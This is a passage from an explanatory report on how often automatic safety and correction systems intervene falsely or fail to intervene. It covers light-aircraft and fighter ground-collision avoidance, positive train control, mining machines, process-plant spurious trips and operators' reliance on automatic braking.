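The researchers looked for false activations using data from real flights. Most aircraft broadcast their position and speed by radio, and the team collected these broadcasts from Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport, near Los Angeles, from January to April 2021. The signals arrive at most once a second and do not include the bank angle. The researchers calculated the missing values from the aircraft's movement, without allowing for wind, and estimated its position between signals. They then ran the collision software on each moment of the flight to see whether it would have taken over.

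In 3,377 hours of recorded flying, the software would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour. The recordings consisted of 8,241 flight segments, each with no gap in the data longer than 30 seconds, and the software would have activated at least once in 34% of them. The average segment lasted only 25 minutes, so the share would probably have been higher for longer flights.

The rate of two per hour counts all activations. Some were justified, so the rate of false activations is somewhat lower. On one training flight, the pilot was practising emergency landings, and the researchers judged several activations to be warranted. A safe landing also doesn't show that an activation was false, because the pilot may still have passed dangerously close to a hill.

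The activations were also unevenly spread. Two-thirds of the segments had none, while about 4% had five or more. Based on the published percentages, this 4% produced roughly 43% of all activations, averaging about eight per segment. An hourly average would therefore mislead both a pilot flying between towns and an instructor practising landings all afternoon.

Training flights had the most activations, mainly because of "touch-and-go" landings, in which the pilot touches the runway briefly, takes off again and repeats the circuit. An aircraft has to fly close to the ground to land, so the software includes a rectangle around each known runway where it does not activate. The researchers found several ways for this to fail:

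- The rectangles were narrow, so the software often activated just before the aircraft reached the runway.
- Errors in the satellite position put an aircraft outside the rectangle when it was really over the runway.
- Some pilots used landing places that were not on the software's list of runways.
- In less than 1% of the recordings, the altitude dropped to almost zero within seconds because the broadcast data were wrong.

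The altitude errors come from the recordings and might not occur in an aircraft that runs the software on its own sensors, but the other problems could occur in real use.

The researchers tested the value of the rectangles on 2,318 segments from March 2021, with nearly 930 hours of flying.

| | Without runway rectangles | With runway rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3,482 | 1,819 |
| Activations per hour | 3.7 | 2.0 |
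| Segments with at least one activation | 60% | 34% |

The team suggests replacing the rectangles with a set distance from the nearest airstrip. This would remove many of the remaining false activations, but it would also remove all protection within that distance, even for a pilot about to hit a hill while landing. Keeping the false activations is also dangerous, because a sudden automatic climb or turn during landing could put the aircraft at risk.

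Hook and colleagues conclude that the software tends towards high protection and many nuisance activations. In the simulations, most activations left a comfortable gap above the terrain. The designers could therefore make the software wait a little longer before activating, though the crashes near stall speed suggest that this would reduce protection somewhat.

### Why the fighter's designers put nuisance first

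The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) explains that the designers explicitly ranked preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. A pilot who switches the system off because of nuisance activations loses all of its protection. With earlier systems that only warned, pilots quickly learned to ignore the alarms or disabled them because so many were false, according to work that Hook and colleagues cite. If half the pilots switch off a system with a 98% protection rate, it protects against only 49% of the dangers, far less than a system with a 90% rate that everyone leaves on.

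The F-35's test director gave a related reason in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, saying that the first objective is to do no harm and that the system must not cause an accident itself.

A fighter can also wait longer than a Cessna before it has to recover. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, describes how the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Very few pilots would deliberately leave a recovery that late, so an activation is unlikely to interrupt something the pilot meant to do. Whitcomb and colleagues developed their criteria for nuisance activations using a recovery system that pilots trigger themselves, which presumably showed them when pilots would choose to recover.

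Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force, which operates the aircraft, counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s in 2022, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (November 2025) still gave that count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which may be an older total. The laboratory helped develop the system, so none of these counts comes from an independent body.

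The counts also depend on what qualifies as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin counts only one of the three F-22 incidents as a save. In that incident, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot rolled the aircraft to 135 degrees, partly upside down, and the nose kept dropping. The software took over at 13,520 feet and finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.

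The Air Force Safety Center also counts a 2016 incident over the Gulf of Mexico, although the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. By the definition used here, that was a warning, not an intervention. In the third case, in 2021, the software pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive towards the Pacific. The Safety Center and the F-22 programme office reviewed all three and classed them as saves, while another safety office in the Defense Department accepted only the Alaska incident. Experts with flight data and pilot interviews disagreed about three events, so a mine manager who classifies hundreds of truck stops from short video clips will make some mistakes.

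A count of saves gives A but not M, F or H. Hook and colleagues provide some evidence about M. By 2021, the system had saved 11 pilots, and no aircraft equipped with it had flown into the ground under control. But 11 successes without a failure show only that the true protection rate is above about 76%, at 95% confidence. Tests provide stronger evidence about the recovery manoeuvre. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the failure rate would be below about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. But the test pilots had to provoke the recoveries, so we can learn little from them about false activations in normal flying.

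A rough calculation shows why the designers care so much about false activations. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, and 12 saves in about eight years is roughly one for every 400 aircraft-years. If each aircraft flies 250 hours a year, that is one save per 100,000 hours. If the system activated twice an hour, as the light-aircraft software did, pilots would experience about 200,000 activations for every save.

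The US Navy and Marine Corps have tested a related system on the older F/A-18 Hornet. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that one squadron flew 32 flights to test dives and recoveries, another flew 16 over desert and mountains to check for false activations, and two squadrons then flew 16 more. Even if the desert and mountain flights had no false activations, the true rate could be as high as one flight in six, at 95% confidence. The test team can learn more from the same number of flights by choosing ones that are especially likely to trigger the system. But showing that false activations happen less than once per 1,000 hours in ordinary use would take about 3,000 hours without one.

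### What US railroads must report

Positive train control is an automated system that US law requires on many railway lines. *Greener Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* explains that it uses satellite positioning, radio links and computers to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement over wrongly set switches. If the crew does not slow the train in time, the system applies the brakes. The industry calls this an enforcement.

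Railroads have to report how the system performs on each section of track. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Report of PTC System Performance* contains the form and its definitions. Most entries correspond roughly to the counts above.

| What railroads report | Definition | Related count |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcements | All enforcements by the system | A and F together |
| Prevented accidents | Enforcements where "it is reasonable to assume" the system prevented an accident or incident | A, in part |
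| Initialization failures | The system does not activate on a train | M, indirectly |
| Cut outs | A person disables the system en route, or it disables itself | M, indirectly |
| Malfunctions | The system does not perform a required function | M, indirectly |
| Train-miles | Distance travelled under the system | H |

The form comes with invented sample data to illustrate the calculation. On one imaginary section of track, trains cover 440,004 miles and the system makes three enforcements, or 6.8 per million train-miles. One of the three prevented an accident, but the other two may also have been correct. An enforcement is correct if the train was about to run past a stop signal, even if the track beyond was empty and there would have been no accident. The share of correct enforcements in this example could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

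Unnecessary stops occur, and the agency's *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (2026) says they can significantly affect railway operations. The researchers developed tools to measure the effect. But the quarterly form has no separate category for these stops, so it can't be used to calculate a false-intervention rate.

In all three types of failure, part or all of the protection was absent. A train without working protection is in danger only if its crew also makes a mistake, so these failures are not missed interventions either. They are still useful because railroads can count them without waiting for an accident and must identify the source of each one, such as the locomotive, the trackside equipment or the radio link. An industrial site could record the same information about its automatic brakes, including every time somebody switches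 one off.

Railroads report these figures to a regulator and decide for themselves which enforcements probably prevented an accident. A railroad has some reason to report many such enforcements, since they justify an expensive system, but each one also means that its crew made a serious mistake. Railroads can ask the regulator to keep all or part of a report confidential.

The agency may require these reports quarterly only if it finds that doing so is in the public interest and publishes its reasons. Otherwise, the law makes it require them less often, but at least twice a year. In *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), the agency kept the reports quarterly, explaining that the figures on prevented accidents help it evaluate the system's benefits. In *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025), it removed a duplicate twice-yearly requirement from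 its own regulations, but the quarterly requirement in the statute remains.

National accident statistics can't replace these reports. *Greener Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* puts the fall in the train accident rate since 2005 at 31% and credits train control with helping to reduce the most catastrophic types of accident. But the paper dates the system's implementation to late 2020, and the overall rate includes many accidents that train control does not address, such as those at road crossings.

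### Figures from industrial machines

Researchers and suppliers have often described the errors of collision avoidance systems in mines without counting them. ISTVS reports many false interventions in South Africa but gives no number, and the suppliers Rowland interviewed gave no frequencies. The University of Pretoria's researchers tested their own method in simulation. None of these sources provides a field rate, which would require counting false or missed interventions over a known number of hours on working machines.

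Sites can already collect much of the data they need. For example, a contractor with Caterpillar's rollers could have two people separately review the video clips of emergency stops, and publish how often they disagreed. Dividing the number of false stops by the operating hours would give a fairly good value for F / H. The clips wouldn't give the protection rate, because there is no clip of a person the system failed to detect.

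Accident reports can partly fill that gap. For example, investigators could record whether a truck's automatic brake acted, and whether it acted in time, in the extra reports that New South Wales now requires after vehicle interactions. They would find the most serious missed interventions, but not the many times the system missed a person who stepped aside.

The same counts apply to forklifts, cranes and presses, but hours are not always the best denominator. A press that completes a cycle every five seconds makes 720 cycles an hour, so one false stop an hour affects one cycle in 720. At the same rate, a crane that lifts six loads an hour has a false stop on one lift in six, which its crew would find much more annoying.

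A supplier's claim that a system is "99% effective" could mean that its detector finds 99% of the people in a set of images, that the machine stopped in 99 of 100 staged tests, or that 99% of its interventions were right. A detector that finds 99% of people can still be useless on a machine that stops too slowly. Even an accurate rate from the field can make a problem seem smaller than it is. At one false stop per machine in each eight-hour shift, 50 trucks working around the clock would have 150 false stops a day.

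### How far results from aircraft and trains carry over

Aircraft and trains have much better records of interventions than most industrial machines. Their figures may not apply to industrial machines, though, because the work differs in ways that affect both false and missed interventions.

| | Aircraft near terrain | Train on a controlled line | Loader or truck on a worksite |
|---|---|---|---|
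| Where the hazard is | Fixed ground | On or beside the track | Anywhere, including people on foot |
| How well the map matches | Terrain rarely changes | Track and signals rarely change | Layout can change daily |
| What counts as an error | A path into the ground | Exceeding a set limit | Often depends on what the operator intends |
| When work is close to the hazard | Mainly take-off and landing | Mainly near other trains, work zones and the end of the line | Much of the shift |

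The last row is probably the most important for false interventions. The vast majority of the Cessnas' activations occurred around airports, where planes have to fly close to the ground. A loader similarly has to work close to trucks for much of the day. With equally sensitive software, it could therefore have more activations than the light aircraft's two an hour, a rate that already makes the software hard to accept in a cockpit.

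Maps are also harder to maintain on a worksite than at an airport, because an excavator may move several times a week while runways stay in place. A mine could draw rectangles on a map around its loading areas, where the automatic brake would allow a close approach to a truck, much as the aircraft software allows a low approach to a runway. If nobody updates the rectangle when the excavator moves, the trucks get false interventions at the new loading point and less protection at the old one. Satellite position errors cause the same problems at the edge of a loading area as at the edge of a runway.

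Intent is clearer in the air as well. According to The Aviationist, spatial disorientation was the most common cause of the incidents in which Auto GCAS saved a fighter. A disoriented or unconscious pilot does not mean to fly into the ground, whereas a loader operator who approaches a truck usually does mean to get close to it. Auto GCAS can also hold off until almost no pilot would still be planning to recover, but a system on a haul truck has to act earlier because the truck takes a long distance to stop.

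Pilots and train crews are licensed and learn specific procedures for their equipment, but an operator on a building site may use a hired machine without knowing that it can brake by itself. A protection rate from simulation, such as the Cessna's, does not account for how such an operator reacts when the machine brakes.

Even on the railway, some protection depends on people watching for hazards that are not on any map. Under "restricted speed" rules, a crew must be ready to stop for whatever appears on the track ahead. In September, the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) warned railroads about these rules after a series of accidents, and stressed that they also apply where train control is operating. It had found too little realistic testing of whether crews comply. Restricted-speed work resembles a worksite more closely than running between signals does, so enforcement counts from ordinary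 running are a poor guide to it.

The figures apply better to some industrial machines than to others. An overhead crane runs on fixed rails, and a factory can mark permanent areas its load must not enter. A press stays in one place, and its guard can stop it whenever a hand crosses a set line, whatever the operator intended. For these machines, as for trains, engineers can define most errors in advance and test the system against each one. A loader in a busy yard needs its own field trial, and the yard may have to repeat it when the layout or the traffic changes.

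## Waste saved and waste caused by corrections

A needless stop may delay a loader for a few seconds but halt an oil plant for several hours, so a count of false interventions doesn't show how much waste they cause. Whether corrections are worthwhile depends on how much waste the right ones prevent and how much the wrong ones cause.

| | What a right correction can save | What a wrong correction can cost |
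|---|---|---|
| Material | Scrap, rework, spilled product | A lost batch, good parts thrown away |
| Time | Repairs and cleaning up | Delay, then a slow restart |
| Energy | Heating or machining parts that end up as scrap | Reheating a process that has cooled |
| Machine | Collision damage, broken tools, overloading | Brake wear, stress from extra stops and starts |
| Emissions | Leaks, fuel burned on rework | Gas burned off when a plant shuts down |

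A wrong correction can also cause the loss it was meant to prevent. For example, a moisture sensor that reads too high can make a dryer run hotter and scorch a batch, even though the operator had set the dryer correctly.

### How sure the system should be

Let p be the probability that the operator is making a costly error, given what the system has measured so far. C_false is the cost of a false intervention, and C_missed is the extra loss if the system fails to correct a real error. If the system intervenes, the expected waste is (1 − p) C_false. If it does nothing, the expected loss is p C_missed. Intervening is cheaper when

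p C_missed > (1 − p) C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a false stop costs $200 and a collision costs $200,000, the system should stop the machine whenever the probability of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. If wrongly changing a process setting costs $400 and leaving a real fault uncorrected costs $600, the system should change the setting only if the probability of a fault exceeds 40%.

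Safety interventions and quality corrections need different limits because swapping them would be expensive. With a limit of 0.1%, the system would change the setting even when the probability of a fault was 5%, wasting $380 on average to save $30. With a limit of 40%, the emergency brake would not engage at a 30% chance of a collision, losing $60,000 on average to save $140.

The formula assumes that the correction works. If it prevents the loss only half the time, C_missed is effectively halved. The limit for the collision rises to 0.2%, which is still very low, but the limit for the setting rises from 40% to 57%. A system whose corrections to settings often fail should therefore make fewer of them.

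The $200,000 is also the cost of a collision, not of an error that might lead to one. If only one dangerous manoeuvre in 1,000 ends in a collision, missing one costs $200 on average. The system would then need to be 50% sure that the manoeuvre was dangerous before a $200 stop paid for itself. A designer who confuses the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre with the probability of a collision can set the limit wrong by a factor of several hundred.

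Money is a poor measure when the collision could kill someone. *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt to Achieve Improvements* (Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh, 2021) refers to British guidance under which a company may have to spend up to ten times the calculated benefit on a measure that prevents deaths. Applying a factor of ten to the collision lowers the limit to 0.01%. At that limit, the system could make nearly 10,000 false stops for each collision it prevented. The formula ignores the chance that someone would switch the system off long before then.

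### What unnecessary stops cost US railroads

On railways, much of the cost of a false intervention is delay. The Federal Railroad Administration's July 2026 study of positive train control estimates how often trains stop unnecessarily and how much time they lose. A research team from Transportation Technology Center, now MxV Rail, worked on it from September 2018 to November 2021. Four unnamed railroads supplied usable help-desk records, which covered various periods between January 2018 and October 2020. The researchers estimated the delay as follows:

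1. They matched each record to a type of event, such as a failed onboard computer, a lost radio message or a crew error.
2. They calculated the average running time between events of each type.
3. A spreadsheet model estimated how long one such event would delay the train, along with any trains that had to wait behind it or pass it.
4. They combined the delay with the frequency of each event and the traffic on 366 sections of the network.

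The researchers left out delays that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a broken signal. They also compared the model with an established railway simulator for six types of event and considered the results close enough to be reliable. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they had adjusted the model after earlier comparisons.

| Railroad | Delay per 100,000 train-miles | Unnecessary stops per million train-miles | Loss of average speed | Time with the system active |
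|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 hours | 329 | 0.24% | 99.48% |
| B | 33.0 hours | 464 | 0.81% | 99.75% |
| C | 7.3 hours | 139 | 0.18% | 99.87% |
| D | 6.2 hours | 126 | 0.15% | 99.89% |
| All four, weighted by traffic | 8.2 hours | 183 | 0.20% | 99.79% |

The combined rate is about one unnecessary stop every 5,500 miles, or about 220 hours of running at the average speed of 24.6 mph. On a 500-mile trip, the average delay would be about two and a half minutes. Roughly one such trip in eleven would include an unnecessary stop, and a few trains would lose hours. Railroad B did much worse, partly because it had more onboard faults and crew errors than usual, and partly because its trips were shorter, so errors made once per trip added more to its rate per mile.

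An older industry goal was no more than one false enforcement per million train-miles. The rate of 183 uses a newer measure that also counts trains that had to stop for a fault without the system applying the brakes, so it can't be compared directly with that goal.

The delay figures also overstate how much delay false interventions cause, because they include delay from some correct interventions, such as when a crew braked too late and the system stopped the train. The count of unnecessary stops seems to leave these out, since the total delay fell but the count stayed the same when the researchers modelled fewer human errors.

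Human errors by crews, dispatchers and maintenance staff caused the most delay overall. Onboard software faults caused the most unnecessary stops, while onboard hardware faults contributed most to trains running unprotected. If the hardware failed during a trip, the crew often had to disconnect the system and finish the trip at reduced speed without its protection.

The researchers recommended reducing human errors first, through training, mentoring and equipment that is easier to use. They estimated that making these errors 2.5 times rarer would reduce total delay by more than 18%, and making them five times rarer by more than 25%. They also recommended predictive maintenance. If hardware faults became 2.5 times rarer, trains would spend 45% less time without protection. Keeping tested spare locomotives at key locations would reduce total delay by only about 7%, even if it cut replacement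 time from 90 minutes to 30.

These estimates depend on help-desk records of uneven quality. At one railroad, staff could not identify the cause of more than 30% of events in early 2020. The researchers wanted railroads to use automatic logs in a standard format, and warned that their recommendations were not yet a fully reliable plan. They did not calculate whether the improvements would save more money than they cost. Onboard software became more reliable throughout 2020, so the current rate of unnecessary stops is probably lower.

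An industrial site could make the same kind of estimate. If a haul truck stops for two minutes and holds up three others for that time, the site loses eight truck-minutes, although the stopped truck's own record shows only two.

### Scrap and accuracy in factories

A factory can measure the benefit of a quality correction more directly, by comparing scrap with and without it for the same product, material and machine. Suppliers use "correction" both for changing a setting that an operator chose badly and for ordinary process control, which keeps a machine close to a correct setting. A useful comparison has to separate the two, because only the first corrects a human error.

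The distinction matters for one of the clearer published results, which comes from machining. Mitsubishi Electric and AIST, a Japanese research institute, developed software for computer-controlled cutting machines. The software estimates how far the tool is from its commanded position and corrects the error during the cut, but only when confidence in the estimate is high enough, much as in the cost formula. In tests, accuracy was 51% better than with error correction that did not use AI, according to Metrology News' *Real-Time Equipment AI Adjustments Set To Improve Manufacturing Quality and Productivity*.

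The comparison with an existing correction method is a strength, because almost any correction could beat none. But the software doesn't correct the operator's errors, so if an operator enters the wrong dimension, it helps the machine cut to that dimension more accurately. The published account also doesn't report the number of parts or the scrap rate.

Whether better accuracy reduces scrap depends on how much error the customer accepts. Suppose machining errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 micrometres, and the improvement reduces this to 9.8. If the customer accepts errors of up to 30 micrometres, scrap falls from about 13% to 0.2%. If the customer accepts up to 100 micrometres, the improvement saves almost nothing because there was almost no scrap to begin with.

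The companies also used the method to estimate the load on a robot arm and adjust its acceleration, which reduced cycle times by 20% compared with the same robot without AI. This improves output, but again the AI was not correcting an operator's error.

Some planned systems come closer to correcting an operator's settings. *AI-based solutions for Industrial Equipment Use*, by Gómez González, Espadas and colleagues, describes a calibration tool that learns from the settings of experienced users, with trials planned on stone-cutting and plastic blow-moulding machines. For blow moulding, it would choose settings to suit targets for production time, material and energy. A separate adaptive controller would retune a machine as it wears. This is process control, though the user would decide whether to accept the retuning. The project's description gives no measured savings for either tool.

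GE Appliances uses cameras to detect assembly mistakes at a plant in Georgia. If a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven, for example, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music so that staff come and fix the problem. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) reports that the company estimates halting an assembly line can cost $300 to $500 a minute, and that each percentage point of improvement in its manufacturing performance is worth $1.5 million to $2 million a year. These estimates cover all the company's improvements, including better maintenance and repair, so they don't measure what the cameras save.

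The cost of a halted line still gives a rough idea of when such a stop is worthwhile. At $400 a minute, a false stop of two minutes costs $800. If the mistake affects a single oven, and repairing it at the end of the line costs $200, the camera system should stop the line only when it estimates at least an 80% chance of a real fault. If a worker has picked up a box of wrong gaskets and the next 20 ovens will have the same fault, missing it costs $4,000 and the threshold falls to 17%. It may therefore be cheaper to tag a single doubtful oven for inspection and stop the line only when the fault repeats.

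Showing that a correction reduces scrap takes a fairly large trial. Suppose a factory expects scrap to fall from 3% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 3,800 parts made with the correction and as many without. It would need more if faults come in runs, because 20 bad parts from one worn tool provide little more evidence than one. Switching the correction on and off between shifts is better than comparing this year with last year, when the material and the staff may have been different.

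### False trips in process plants

Oil, gas and chemical plants have safety functions that shut equipment down when a pressure, temperature or level passes a limit, whatever the operator is doing. Engineers call a shutdown without a real danger a spurious trip. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains that the international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function, but gives no formula for calculating it. Designers often neglect this rate because they concentrate on whether the function will work when there is a real danger.

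A spurious trip usually leaves the plant in a safe state, but shutting down and restarting can be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) list lost production, stress on components and hazards during the return to normal operation as consequences. Ye adds that each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. A spurious trip can also start a new emergency, for example by closing a valve on a vessel's outlet while liquid or gas continues to flow in.

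Ansari and colleagues calculate the cost of a shutdown at an imaginary plant that separates 5,000 barrels of oil a day. A faulty sensor indicates a high liquid level, and the safety function shuts the plant down. Operators need about 15 minutes to complete the shutdown, 30 minutes to decide on a restart and two and a half hours to start up, a total the example rounds to three hours. A more severe shutdown, which also releases the plant's pressure, takes five hours.

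Three hours of lost output is 625 barrels, worth $37,500 at $60 a barrel. In the example, only 25% to 75% of this value counts as lost, because the oil can still be produced later. At the assumed rate of one such fault every ten years, the average loss is $938 to $2,813 a year.

The effects of one false reading can also spread through a plant. In another example from the same source, a false level reading causes a trip that closes the inlet of a vessel shared by two production lines. The compressors then receive no gas and stop. If the pressure-relief route is large enough, the plant burns off the gas. Otherwise, pressure builds up in the previous vessel and causes a second trip, then liquid builds up in the vessel before that and causes a third, until the whole plant has stopped.

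The rate of one fault per sensor every ten years is assumed, not measured, and the rate for a whole plant depends heavily on how many sensors can stop it. If 50 sensors could each shut the plant down alone, it would have about five false trips a year.

Broader loss figures are too general to show how much waste corrections save or cause. An article from ISA, a professional society for automation, cites older estimates that the process industries lose about 5% of their output to unscheduled shutdowns, and that unplanned downtime costs US petrochemical companies $10 billion to $20 billion a year. These figures include losses from equipment failures and operator errors as well as false trips.

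### Using several sensors and a vote

Engineers can reduce spurious trips by adding sensors and requiring more than one to detect the danger. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, the plant is better protected but has more false trips. If both must agree, false trips become rare, but one failed sensor can prevent a necessary shutdown. Three sensors with a majority vote can tolerate one false signal or one failed sensor.

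Ye derives the rate of spurious trips for such arrangements. If r is the rate at which one sensor gives false signals, T the average repair time and b the share of faults that affect all the sensors at once, the rate for two out of three is

6 (1 − b)² r² T + b r

The first term covers separate faults. Any of the three sensors can fail first, and either of the other two can then fail before somebody repairs the first. The second term covers shared causes, such as a technician calibrating all three sensors wrongly.

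The table assumes one false signal per sensor every ten years, a repair time of 72 hours and a 10% share of common faults. It also assumes that each sensor has a 1% chance of not responding to a real danger, with the same 10% share of common faults.

| Arrangement | False trips | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | One in 10 years | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | One in 5 years | 0.11% |
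| Two sensors, both must agree | One in 99 years | 1.9% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | One in 96 years | 0.12% |

The majority vote gives nearly the best result in both columns, which helps explain why many plants have adopted it. Without shared faults, it would produce one false trip in about 2,000 years, so nearly all the remaining false trips in this example come from shared causes. Adding more sensors of the same type would therefore barely help, but using sensors of a different type or having a second technician check the calibration could help more.

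The 10% share may differ between the two kinds of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that false activations and failures to act can have different causes. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

In the oil plant, Ansari and colleagues put the cost of adding sensors and a majority vote at $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years, which is less than even the lower estimate of the loss, $938. But they assume that voting prevents every false trip and that the extra sensors need no maintenance. With the common faults in the table, voting prevents about 90% of the trips. At the lower estimate, this saves $840 a year, only $40 more than the yearly cost, and one maintenance visit could use up the difference. At the higher estimate, the investment still pays easily.

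Plants can also lose some of the benefit by using the same three sensors for both process control and safety. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors Using the Mid-Value* (2021) describes facilities that do this without really analysing the combination. They feed the middle of the three readings to the controller and use the same sensors for the safety vote. If two sensors read too low, the controller lets the level rise, and the same two readings prevent the shutdown.

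Designers of mobile machines also have to choose whether either sensor can trigger the brake or both must agree. The earlier pair, a camera that misses one person in 1,000 and a radar that misses one in 100, achieves its low combined miss rate only if either sensor can trigger the brake. If both must agree, the pair misses about one person in 90, which is worse than either sensor alone. A supplier that advertises two sensors should therefore explain how the machine combines them.

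Voting among sensors can't prevent a false intervention when their readings are correct. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a welding flame, which isn't a fire. Three flame detectors would all detect it.

*Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) suggests starting with a low trip limit, which protects new equipment but causes more trips, and raising it once the operation is mature. This is reasonable for a particle accelerator, where the main risk is to the equipment. On a machine that works near people, a first year without recorded incidents is weak evidence for raising the limit, because missed interventions often go unrecorded.

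## How operators adapt to being corrected

Operators may start relying on a correcting machine to catch their mistakes, or lose skills they no longer practise. They may also ignore its interventions, fight them or switch the system off. Estimates of what the machine saves usually assume that its operator works as before. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes over-trust, which exceeds the system's reliability, from under-trust, which falls short of it. The same operator can show both, for example by relying on a rear camera in fog and dismissing a correct alarm next to a truck.

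### Relying on the system to catch mistakes

Suppose a system catches a share c of dangerous errors, and operators who know it is there make k times as many errors as before. The number of errors that get through is then multiplied by

k (1 − c)

If the system catches 90% of errors, operators would have to make ten times as many to cancel its benefit, but only twice as many if it catches half. A smaller increase in errors cancels the benefit for hazards the system detects poorly. For example, a loader operator who stops looking back because of the camera stops noticing crouching people, whom the camera may also miss.

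Road trucks provide some of the best data on what drivers do around automatic braking. In *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour*, Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025) analysed tens of thousands of recordings (the exact number is confidential) from Volvo and Renault trucks registered in France and Germany, covering 2019 to 2021. The study comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and two of the three researchers also worked at Volvo.

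The trucks' system responds to a possible rear-end collision in up to four stages:

1. A red light comes on.
2. The light flashes and an alarm sounds.
3. The truck brakes lightly.
4. The truck brakes hard, at more than 5 m/s².

The system can skip stages if the danger develops quickly. Each time it brakes, the truck saves five readings a second from the three seconds before and the three seconds after. The data therefore leave out every occasion when a warning alone was enough.

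The driver was already braking when the alarm sounded in about 77% of the recordings, braked afterwards in another 22%, and did not brake at all in about 0.3%. The system braked hard in only 4.8% of the recordings, and in 98% of those the driver was already braking. On these trucks, the automatic brake mostly added force to a stop that the driver had begun.

Schindler and colleagues then looked closely at two small groups of recordings in which the driver had not braked before the system acted.

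| | Alarm before the driver braked (117 recordings) | Hard braking before the driver braked (56 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the vehicle ahead | 1.23 seconds | 0.92 seconds |
| Gap shorter than 1 second | 44% | 54% |
| Driver classed as "out of the loop" | 57% | 65% |
| Driver never braked during the recording | 2% | 16% |

German law requires a gap equivalent to about 2.25 seconds for heavy trucks, so these drivers were following very closely. They may have done so because they trusted the brake, or drivers who always follow closely may trigger it more often. The researchers had no comparison group without the system, and they chose these recordings because the drivers reacted late, so the percentages don't describe truck drivers in general.

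"Out of the loop" is also an inference. The researchers applied the label when a driver took at least a second to brake or lift off the accelerator after the vehicle ahead began to slow. They had no video from the cab, so they couldn't distinguish a driver who was watching calmly from one who was reading a phone. In about 31% of the alarm recordings, the driver had a foot on the accelerator before the alarm and kept it there. In another 3%, the driver pressed the accelerator again towards the end of the alarm, possibly to override the system. Some of these drivers may have considered the alarm a nuisance.

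Earlier research reviewed by Schindler and colleagues gives little sign that warnings make truck drivers follow more closely. In a field study of 18 drivers, gaps fell below one second in 15.9% of following events with a collision warning and 16.3% without it. Car drivers seem to rely more on automatic braking. In a field study of 2,000 US passenger cars, drivers did not brake in 48% of automatic braking events. The car systems may have braked at a different point than the truck systems, so this doesn't prove that car drivers were more careless.

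In another study in the review, trucks with automatic emergency braking had 44% fewer rear-end crashes. This figure includes the effect of any change in how the drivers behaved, so drivers' reliance on the system apparently did not cancel the benefit. But companies that buy such trucks may also train their drivers better, which could explain part of the reduction.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

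The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about skill loss in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants where automatic controls run the process and the operator takes over when something goes wrong. She explained that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hardest. Operators then do these tasks with less practice, because the automation has taken over the easy work that kept their skills fresh.

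An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Timing deteriorates without practice, so a formerly skilled operator who has spent years watching screens may overshoot like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades. Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process before taking control. Operators in manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who takes over from failed automation may have only seconds.

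Watching the automation is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. The most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may therefore require the most training.

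An emergency brake on a loader reverses this arrangement. The operator drives all day and the system takes over for a moment, so the operator still gets plenty of practice at ordinary steering and braking. In the illustrative mine used earlier, each truck had one false intervention every 100 hours and one dangerous error every 10,000. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would therefore experience about 20 false interventions a year and make one dangerous error every five years. Interventions this rare seem unlikely to make anyone forget how to drive.

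The argument still applies to habits that the brake makes seem unnecessary, such as looking behind before reversing, and to failures of the brake itself. An operator who needs the brake once in five years has almost no chance of noticing that it stopped working last month, so the machine has to test it automatically and show clearly when it is unavailable.

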